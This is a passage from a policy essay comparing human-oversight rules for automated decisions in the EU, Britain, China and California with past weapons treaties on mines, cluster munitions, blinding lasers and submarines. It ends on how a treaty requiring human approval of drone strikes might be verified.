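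Article 2, however, exempts systems that a state or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. A European manufacturer would therefore not breach Article 14 by building a military drone that chooses its own targets. If the manufacturer sold the drone's recognition software to a police force, the Act would apply to that use.

### A delay of sixteen months

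An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the human-oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force six days before the original start date. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms both new dates.

Competitiveness was one of the stated reasons for the deal. The EU minister speaking for the Council's Cypriot presidency said it would strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty and "overall competitiveness", according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*, but she also cited legal certainty and smoother, more uniform implementation. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the aims as simplification, a lighter regulatory burden and a response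 to acknowledged problems in applying the Act. One such problem was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards firms were supposed to follow.

The delay was also part of a much wider programme. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to chemicals. European leaders were evidently worried about the cost of regulation in general, and an AI race with China or the United States can explain only part of that worry.

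The EU postponed the oversight duty but left the text of Article 14 unchanged, and the delay applies equally to American and Chinese firms selling in Europe. This suggests that foreign competition was not the overriding concern, since the EU could have weakened the duty permanently. Still, legislators may postpone it again, particularly if firms spend the extra time lobbying instead of preparing.

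### From Europe to Britain, China and California

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let them obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Legislation can also authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

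The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because a company could have a clerk approve everything the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on the score, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

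Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by machine alone, which Article 22 generally prohibited, provided they inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A loan applicant rejected by software can still get a human to look at her case, but only if she asks after she has been turned down.

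Ministers promoted the wider Act as a way to boost the economy, so this is probably the closest thing to a Delaware effect among these laws. But Britain kept the right to human intervention and defined an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to count a token human reviewer as oversight. Britain also had a reason to limit how far it loosened the rules. British firms benefit from an EU decision that lets European companies send them personal data freely, and the EU could withdraw that decision if British protections fell too low.

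China has its own civilian oversight duties. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. When such a decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means. The article clearly resembles the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung considered China more likely than the United States to copy EU rules on AI because it had already adopted many EU-inspired laws, but they doubted that it would protect individuals from the state's own uses of AI.

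That doubt seems right for surveillance, but China does limit the use of AI in its courts. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told the country's courts that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place. This is an instruction to officials and gives defendants no independent body to complain to, but it shows that the Chinese state can see reasons to keep a human in charge of its own decisions. If a Western government weakened its civilian rules on the ground that China has none, its premise would be false.

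California's new law is narrower than any of these but stricter about human review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline a worker, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that when an employer relies *primarily* on a system's output, a human must corroborate the decision from the underlying information or from other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading, and a manager who merely clicked "approve" would break the law.

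The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The penalty is small, but if checking a dismissal takes a reviewer an hour at $60, one penalty costs more than eight reviews. Employers and unions can waive the law in a collective agreement. Defence and aerospace employers can also keep using such systems where reasonably necessary to comply with federal law or a federal contract.

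Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in October 2025, complaining of "overly broad restrictions", as Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025) reported. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, and business groups had opposed it because of the compliance costs. Business pressure thus narrowed the rule but did not stop it, and its supporters now hope it will spread. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, had said that it would be the first such law in the nation, and ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that a handful of other states are working on similar ones.

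| Rule | Adopted | Decisions covered | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2016 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Must usually be available on request where the law permits the decision |
| China, Article 24 | 2021 | Solely automated decisions with a major influence on a person | Must decide if the person refuses a machine's decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2024 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Must be able to monitor, override and stop the system |
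| Britain, Data (Use and Access) Act | 2025 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Must be available on request after the decision |
| California, SB 947 | 2026 | Firing and discipline, from July 2027 | Must corroborate an output on which the employer primarily relies |

### What happened when firms faced the GDPR

Nobody can yet test whether Article 14 changes what firms do abroad, because its duties have not begun. The best substitute is evidence from the GDPR. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months afterwards, counting how often each site contacted outside technology companies, such as advertisers and analytics services. Websites cut these contacts substantially, including those the GDPR did not legally bind.

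That is evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, although some of the websites the law did not bind may have changed only because their suppliers did. It is weaker evidence that human-oversight rules spread the same way, because an employer that extends human review to everyone has to pay more people. A website that removes a tracking tool for European visitors can remove it for everyone at no cost and may even load faster.

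There is also evidence that strict rules can drive products away. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. But these exits are not evidence that apps moved to countries with laxer law. The study also measured the effect of the whole GDPR, of which Article 22 is a small part. Siegmann and Anderljung cite interviews with German start-ups that were inconclusive about whether the GDPR had helped or hindered innovation.

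Firms would be more likely to leave the EU market if oversight were very expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of complying with the draft AI Act at up to 17% of the investment in a high-risk system. In 2026 the legal scholar Kai Purnhagen and the economist Justus Wesseler described what they call the Icarus effect, in which the EU demands so much that firms leave its market or sell elsewhere, which reduces the market power its influence depends on.

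European employers do not seem to have given up automated management so far. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro, 79% of managers in Europe said their firms had at least one tool for it, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. European law may explain some of the eleven-point gap with the United States, but Japan's much lower figure suggests business habits matter more. The survey does not show how many of those firms let the tool decide alone.

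### A market has a door

Civilian regulators have power over foreign firms because those firms want to sell in the regulators' markets. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a comparison of toy safety in which European authorities ordered ten times as many recalls of Chinese toys as American authorities did, under similar legal standards. Shops in Europe cannot sell a toy that fails the safety test, even if its Chinese maker disagrees with European law and the Chinese government has not signed an agreement.

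This also protects firms that comply. A German bank that pays people to review its loan decisions does not lose German customers to a Chinese lender without reviewers, because the Chinese lender also needs reviewers to lend in Germany. The bank is at a disadvantage only in countries without the rule, and there it can drop the reviewers as well. In the game between two armed states, *l* is the loss from being the only one to keep human oversight. For a civilian rule, *l* is close to zero at home. A country can therefore adopt such a rule by itself and keep it as long as its voters accept the cost.

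A regulator in Berlin can order a foreign lender to stop scoring German applicants, but an army that keeps its human operators has no similar protection against a rival that the rule does not bind. Its government can refuse to buy foreign weapons that lack human control, and treaty members could threaten an outsider's trade, but neither step disarms an enemy that builds its own weapons.

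## What happened to earlier weapons rules when major powers stayed out or broke them?

Earlier weapons rules held up fairly well when major powers stayed out, but much less well once members felt threatened. More than 100 countries have kept the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, although the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. Every major naval power accepted a 1936 rule on submarine warfare, but Germany, Britain and the United States all broke it within a few years. Whether members kept a rule seems to have depended more on how much they expected to lose by following it in a war than on who had joined.

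### Mines without Washington, Moscow or Beijing

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. It resembles a human-oversight rule because it covers mines that their victims set off but not those that a soldier fires by remote control. Members may use a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier triggers it but not if a tripwire does, so they must keep what is called, for drones, a human in the loop.

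The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has 162 members. The 35 states outside it include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP news agency report published by Boursorama.

Ninety-four members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 members report that they have no stockpile, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the findings of the annual Landmine Monitor. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines left.

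Production also fell, even in some countries outside the treaty. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 had stopped by 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Those 40 include Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, which had never joined. But the Monitor's list of countries that make the mines, or will not rule out making them, grew from 12 in 2025 to 15 in 2026. India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing them.

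Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Just over half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. This total is a poor measure of whether the treaty works, because it includes unexploded shells and bombs, and because a mine can kill decades after an army has left. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than 50% as civilians returned home after the Assad government fell. Whether countries are still laying mines is a more direct test. In the latest reporting period, four non-members (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia) laid antipersonnel mines, and so did Ukraine, a member.

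### Washington in and out of step

The United States is the best test of whether the treaty can influence a major power that refuses to join. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused that step. In 2014 President Obama announced that the country would no longer produce or acquire the mines, or use them anywhere except on the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration reversed this policy in January 2020, as Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts. The administration also let regional military commanders, instead of the Pentagon's civilian leaders, decide when to use mines, according to *Issue brief us policy landmines* (2021) from FCNL, a Quaker lobby group.

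President Biden restored the U.S. limits on antipersonnel mines in June 2022 and promised to look for ways to eventually join the treaty banning them. But in November 2024 he agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, officials said the mines would help stop Russian infantry, which was playing a growing part in attacks on Ukrainian positions.

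On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's policy. In his memo, he called mines a "force multiplier" and listed lifting geographic limits as an aim of the next policy, according to Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. A few months later, American aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated areas of Iran. Researchers who examined images from the area thought they were antivehicle mines, according to the 2026 Monitor as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The treaty would not forbid antivehicle mines. The White House has declined to comment.

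For much of 2014 to 2024, American practice was close to what the treaty requires, though the United States had no legal duty to follow it. But a new president could undo the policy with a memo, and both Trump administrations did. Biden, who supported the limits, made an exception when a partner at war needed the weapon.

### Five members leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, though he said Finland faced no immediate military threat. The three Baltic states left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

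The Latvian, Estonian and Finnish armed forces had recently seen little need to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. The Latvian army advised against withdrawal in January 2024. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that modern weapons could achieve the same or a stronger effect, that mines do little against mechanised infantry, and that soldiers would have to watch the minefields day and night. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could meet its military objectives without leaving. The Finnish forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

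These commanders may have been making the best of a rule they didn't expect to change. Still, it is hard to find new military evidence behind the reversal. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that nobody had produced data during Poland's withdrawal showing that mines had held back Russian troops in Ukraine, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*. A government can also leave a treaty to show resolve to an enemy or its own voters, which doesn't require the weapon to work especially well.

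The planned purchases are large, though. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have said it might export some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Those 15 million mines are more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028, roughly as many as it destroyed after joining in 2012.

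Russia's absence did not by itself cause these withdrawals, since all five countries joined although Russia had never been a member, and they stayed for more than a decade. They left after Russia invaded a neighbour, which raised their estimate of *l*, the loss from being the only one to keep the rule. The damage has also been local. Most countries that Russia doesn't threaten have remained members, and Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict. Norway also borders Russia and has not left, so the threat made withdrawal more likely but not inevitable.

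Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The other members replied in their meeting's final report that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

Ukraine said in its official report of April 2025 that it did not produce antipersonnel mines. At the time, one Ukrainian group was raising money on social media to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers, for drones to drop. Human Rights Watch now says that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used such mines in violation of the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty's limit on wartime withdrawal has kept Ukraine legally a member but has not stopped its forces from using the mines.

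### Cluster munitions, and a member that left first

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the weapon, and 112 states are full parties to it. The United States, Russia and China have again not joined, nor have Ukraine, Poland and Romania.

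Members of the cluster munitions convention have a good record of following it. Forty-two of them have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs, and no member reports stocks that it still has to destroy, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). There has been no confirmed use by a member since states adopted the convention.

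Countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions have continued to use and produce the weapons. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them in the year to mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), which also cites evidence of production in nine countries, including China. Of the year's 1,063 known casualties, 927 were recorded in Ukraine, where both armies use cluster munitions.

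The United States supplied some of those weapons, announcing at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. Turkish, American and Bulgarian companies would handle the delivery. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, which forbids members to assist anyone in a banned activity, so the plan could put Bulgaria in breach even though the United States is not a member.

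In December 2025 the United States also voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the convention. Only Russia voted with it. The 138 states in favour included 25 that have not joined the convention.

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Lithuania was the first state to leave any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Twelve days after the withdrawal, its defence minister signed the joint statement on mines.

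Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions out of fear of Russia, but Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania's departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers* argues that leaving may have put Lithuanians at greater risk. A country that fires cluster munitions at an invader leaves the unexploded ones on its own soil. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. The criticism may have embarrassed Lithuania, but it did not persuade the country to rejoin or stop it from leaving a second treaty.

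### A laser that few armies needed

The major powers did join the ban on blinding lasers, which the parties to the CCW adopted as a protocol in 1995. China and Russia joined within a few years, and the United States in 2009. The protocol forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army is known to have used such weapons on any scale since.

Blinding lasers were much easier to give up than mines. Hardly any army had bought one, so there were few stocks to destroy and no units whose tactics depended on them. However, a Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army had been developing a laser that could damage eyes. A soldier who could aim a laser at an enemy's eyes could usually shoot him instead. The lasers were also likely to be small and cheap, so any state that introduced them had to expect its own pilots and tank crews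 to become targets.

The ban's wording also helped, because it let armies keep nearly every laser they had a use for. It does not cover lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if they sometimes blind people by accident, and it allows weapons that only dazzle. In the two-state game, *g*, the military gain from breaking the rule, was therefore smaller than *c*, what the state itself would lose by breaking it, so a state did better by complying whatever its rival did.

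China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons with five specified traits is modeled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and would be just as easy to accept. A narrow ban may still be worth having. Powerful lasers have become far cheaper since then, and a government that wanted to blind enemy soldiers with them would now have to break a treaty.

### Submarines, 1936 to 1946

The rule on submarines required much more. In a protocol signed in London in November 1936, the naval powers agreed that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another vessel was near. More than forty states had accepted the rule by 1939, including Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan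 and the Soviet Union.

A submarine that obeyed the rules had to give up surprise, its main advantage. It had to surface and order the freighter to stop, and on the surface even a small gun could sink it. The delay also gave the freighter's radio operator time to call for help. The submarine had no room for the freighter's crew.

The rule began to fail on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, when a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and against its orders. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. These were reasonable ways to protect sailors, but each made it more dangerous for a submarine to follow the rule. Germany lifted its restrictions in stages and declared zones in which it would sink any ship. In May 1940 Britain ordered its forces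 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Retaliation does not explain all of this. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that the culture of each navy mattered more than the strength of the rule. German submariners had long planned to attack trade, while British admirals thought mainly about battles between warships and were slower to abandon the restrictions. If he is right, peacetime training matters a good deal, and an army that builds its plans around drones without operators will quickly find reasons to use them.

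In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal judged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. It declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that he had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the declared zones and by ordering his crews not to rescue survivors. The judges did not base his sentence on these breaches, citing the British order for the Skagerrak and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that his country had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison for other crimes.

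The rule therefore survived as law, but nobody went to prison for breaking it. Courts might treat a human-oversight rule the same way if both sides dropped it during a war. A commander on trial for letting drones choose their targets would point out that the other side had done the same.

### Do norms reach outsiders?

Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change how states behave even if the strongest ones refuse to join. He studies the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court. On his account, a treaty with many members changes what governments regard as normal conduct, and states that haven't joined then have to justify their conduct by that standard. They may adopt parts of the rule because they give up little by doing so, or because they want to avoid criticism and keep working with allies who have joined.

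The record on mines gives him a fair amount of support. Egypt, Israel and Nepal stopped producing mines without joining the Mine Ban Treaty, and the United States limited their use for years. When Biden sent mines to Ukraine, his government called the decision a "limited exception", conceding that there was a general rule. At least 70 armed groups, which cannot sign treaties, have promised since 1997 to stop using antipersonnel mines, although none made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

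In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A high rate of compliance is not evidence of depth, since states would comply perfectly with a treaty that required nothing.

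They add that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. If a state would gain 1 by cheating, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to deter it, but if a more demanding treaty raises that gain to 5, the penalty has to exceed 5. Negotiators who can't impose such a penalty tend to settle for a shallower rule. Members then keep that rule, but their compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary.

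If the states that join a treaty are mainly those that find it easy to keep, comparing members with outsiders will exaggerate what the treaty achieves. This problem may apply to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its members have not used the weapon since 2008, but few of them have had to fight off an invasion in that time, and countries that expected to need cluster munitions mostly stayed out.

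The withdrawals from the mine treaty also fit this view. The Baltic and Finnish militaries had said they could manage without mines, so membership seemed to require little sacrifice, and their governments left when they came to think they were giving up more. On this view, the treaty reflected their preferences for some years without changing them much.

Finland's earlier history, however, counts against the idea that the treaty attracted only countries that would have given up their mines anyway. Finland stayed out until 2012 because its army relied on mines to defend a long land border, and it then destroyed about a million of them. If it had been willing to give them up without the treaty, it would hardly have needed fifteen years to join. The treaty seems to have led Finland to a choice it would not otherwise have made, even if it could not hold Finland to that choice under threat.

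Ukraine is a rare test case because it belongs to the mine treaty but not the cluster convention, and has used both weapons against the same enemy. It accepted American cluster munitions in 2023 without breaking any treaty commitment. American antipersonnel mines arrived more than a year later, and Ukraine continued to deny in its official reports that it made any of its own. Membership in the mine treaty may therefore have delayed Ukraine's use of mines and made that use less open, but did not prevent it. Even the delay may owe more to the United States' own policy against exporting mines.

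The selection argument explains why members comply, but not why states that never joined would change. For these states, the rival explanation is that mines were losing their value to rich armies with better weapons. American policy in 1992 and Latvian military advice in 2024 both suggest this. Bower and his critics may each be right about part of the record. The norm influenced outsiders when mines were worth little to them, and its influence faded when the war in Ukraine made mines look useful again.

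This history gives supporters of a human-oversight rule some hope for situations where armies would lose little by following it, such as attacks in towns where communications are not jammed. It gives them little reason to expect that disapproval alone would restrain a major power when unsupervised weapons offer a large advantage.

### How an autonomous weapon differs from a mine

Autonomous weapons are more like submarines when states agreed to restrict their use in 1936 than like the anti-personnel mines banned in 1997, because their military value is rising as jamming spreads and software improves. The states that joined the mine ban, which campaigners for a new treaty often cite, gave up an old weapon that many generals thought they could replace.

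| Weapon and rule | Did the major powers join? | Military value when states made the rule | Can the same equipment keep or break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | No | Declining for well-equipped armies | Rarely; a Claymore can |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | No | Disputed | No; the rule bans the weapon itself |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Low | To some extent; a range-finder can blind by accident |
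| Submarines, 1936 | Yes | High | Yes; the rule limits how crews attack |
| Autonomous weapons, proposed | United States and Russia opposed, China uncommitted | Rising | Often; a drone can run with or without an operator's approval |

The last column matters most when members begin to doubt one another. A country that has destroyed its mines needs time to replace them. Finland left the mine-ban treaty in January 2026 and does not plan to start production until 2028. Its neighbours can see the factories and budgets in time to respond. A country with 10,000 drones that need an operator's approval before attacking might need only a software update to remove that requirement. It would not have to leave the oversight treaty first, and other members might learn of the change only after an attack, if at all.

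The mine ban contains a precedent for weapons that can work with or without human control. Members may keep their Claymore mines as long as a soldier sets them off. A Claymore with a tripwire looks different from one that a soldier fires by cable, and removing the tripwire clearly restores human control. A drone, however, may look the same from the outside whichever mode it is in.

Some new mines already resemble autonomous weapons. Russia's POM-3 detects footsteps through the ground and then launches its warhead into the air. Its designers claimed in 2015 that it could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps, but nobody outside the Russian arms industry seems to have confirmed this. If it were true, it would be an argument for regulating how well the mine discriminates instead of banning it. Makers of autonomous drones use the same argument.

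Users of mines also had a reason for restraint that users of autonomous drones mostly do not. A defender lays mines on his own land, where his own farmers and children step on them after the war. If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, it is more likely to do so in enemy-held territory. That makes *c* smaller for the state that launches the drone, so a rule is harder to keep while a rival stays outside it.

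## Can anyone check that a human made the decision?

Some time after an attack, inspectors could establish that somebody at a control station had ordered it. Nobody has a reliable way to confirm beforehand that a drone cannot attack without such an order, or to find out whether the person who gave the order had thought about it.

News reports disagree about whether humans are choosing the targets of AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine. In November 2026 Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* relayed a New York Times report that Russia was using drones that can strike without an operator's final decision. It added that one of these drones had hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July, killing three civilians. The same month, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine as still under remote human control.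 Sailors who survived a submarine attack in 1940 knew whether the submarine had warned them, but survivors of a drone strike cannot tell whether an operator approved it, because the drone looks the same either way.

### The same drone before and after an update

Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting and measuring them, and they can sometimes distinguish missiles that look alike. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the SS-20 but permitted the SS-25. The two were identical from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off.

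Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure on a drone. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that a software switch could be enough to let a drone act without waiting for a "go" signal. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, wrote that inspecting the software would not help much, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and crews could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

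A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors can see guns, bomb bays and the mounts under a wing. But around 40 countries own armed drones, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give them up soon.

How easily a treaty can be verified also depends on which kind of human control it requires. Gubrud and Altmann want a human in the loop, so that every lawful attack begins with a command that a machine can record. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and lets an attack go ahead by doing nothing, so the record can't show whether they were paying attention. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, says supervised and unsupervised systems differ only in degree, because people react so much more slowly than the machines they watch. A treaty that allowed supervised autonomous weapons would therefore be easier for armies to accept but harder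 to verify.

### Looking inside the weapon

Inspectors may need to see only part of a drone's software. In *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes opening only the parts that release the weapon. Inspectors assume that any part the owner keeps closed may contain AI, and they trace every route a command to fire can take to the weapon. If the command can come from a closed part, the drone fails the inspection. A small gatekeeper program could let closed navigation software send coordinates to the weapon but block any order to fire.

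This suits a drone that carries a missile better than a loitering munition, which attacks by flying into its target, so that its navigation software carries out most of the attack. Inspectors could perhaps examine the fuse instead, and require the warhead to stay unarmed until a command arrives by radio. But the drone would then be useless whenever the enemy jammed the link before the operator had chosen a target.

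A command that reaches a weapon by radio could come from a computer at the control station instead of a person, so inspectors would have to examine the station and its communication links as well as the weapon. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann call for routine inspections wherever armies and manufacturers develop, test, make, store or use remotely operated weapons.

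Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for specialised AI chips. He concedes that this could miss small drones, which may need only an ordinary processor. Finding an AI chip also would not prove that a drone attacks without human approval, since a drone that waits for approval may use AI to recognise targets.

Inspectors could detect later changes by keeping a cryptographic hash of the approved software, which is a short code that a mathematical function computes from a file. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words produce a hash of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different hash, and nobody could practically reconstruct the text from the hash. Inspectors could recognise altered software without keeping a copy of the original. But legitimate updates also change the hash, so an army that updated its drones every week would need an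 inspection every week.

Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that picks up the faint radiation from a drone's processor and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. Pentagon-funded research detected malicious software this way more than 99% of the time. But he warns that jamming equipment could disturb the readings, a serious drawback in a war like the one in Ukraine.

### One disputed strike

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks after they have happened. Suppose two hostile states belong to a treaty that requires a human to approve every drone attack. A drone bombs a petrol station, kills three people and returns to its base. The victims' government claims that no human chose the target. With invented times, the scheme would work as follows:

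1. *Unlocking the console.* The operator and her commander use physical keys that contain their identity codes. The weapon does not work without them.
2. *Recording the decision.* At 21:14:03 the operator marks a lorry at the station, and at 21:14:10 she orders the attack. The console saves the video she saw, a camera view of her hands and screen, her commands, and both identity codes. Her army keeps this record.
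3. *Sealing the record.* A "glass box" on the console, whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. It sends both to a second glass box on the drone.
4. *Recording the attack.* The drone's glass box notes that the bomb fell at 21:14:12 and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
5. *Collecting the hashes.* Inspectors from the treaty organisation download the contents of both boxes on their next visit. They do not see the video.
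6. *Opening the record.* Months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting, the inspectors ask the army for the original record. They compute its hash and compare it with the one they hold.

The comparison can have several results:

| What inspectors find | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hashes match, and the order came before the bomb | The army has not altered the record, and the console issued an order first | Who gave the order, and how carefully |
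| The hashes differ | The record has changed since the attack | What the original showed |
| The bomb fell before the order | The order did not cause the attack | Whether a clock was wrong |
| The drone's box has no code from the console | Nothing proves that the two were in contact | Whether the enemy jammed the link or nobody gave an order |
| Neither box has any entry | No registered drone recorded the attack | Whose drone it was |

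If everything matches, the army can refute the charge that its drone acted without any command. But Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave the command, since someone else may have used the operator's key. A hash also protects a record only after it is sealed. If a computer issued the order and supplied fake footage of the operator's hands before then, the hash would match the forgery.

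The scheme cannot show whether the operator thought before pressing the button. She took seven seconds between marking the lorry and ordering the attack. She may have watched the station for an hour and decided carefully, or she may have reflexively approved whatever the software suggested. Gubrud and Altmann would seal only the data from just before she selected the target, so a treaty would need longer recordings to show how long she had watched. If the records showed that she had approved forty attacks in ten minutes, inspectors could reasonably conclude that she hadn't judged each one, but a slower pace would not prove that she had.

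The design of the console can help. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to take one deliberate action to select a target, when there is any doubt about which one she means, and another to attack. They would also require her to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. But Puscas (2022) points out in *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that a good interface is not enough, because human control also depends on training, the setting and how people make decisions under pressure. A crew with a good console may still have learned to approve every attack.

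The army may have a reason to withhold even a genuine record. If the video shows families at the petrol pumps, it clears the army of using an autonomous weapon but may incriminate the operator and her commander in a war crime. The army could not cut out that part, because inspectors can check a hash only against the whole file. To release only some parts, it would have had to seal each part separately beforehand.

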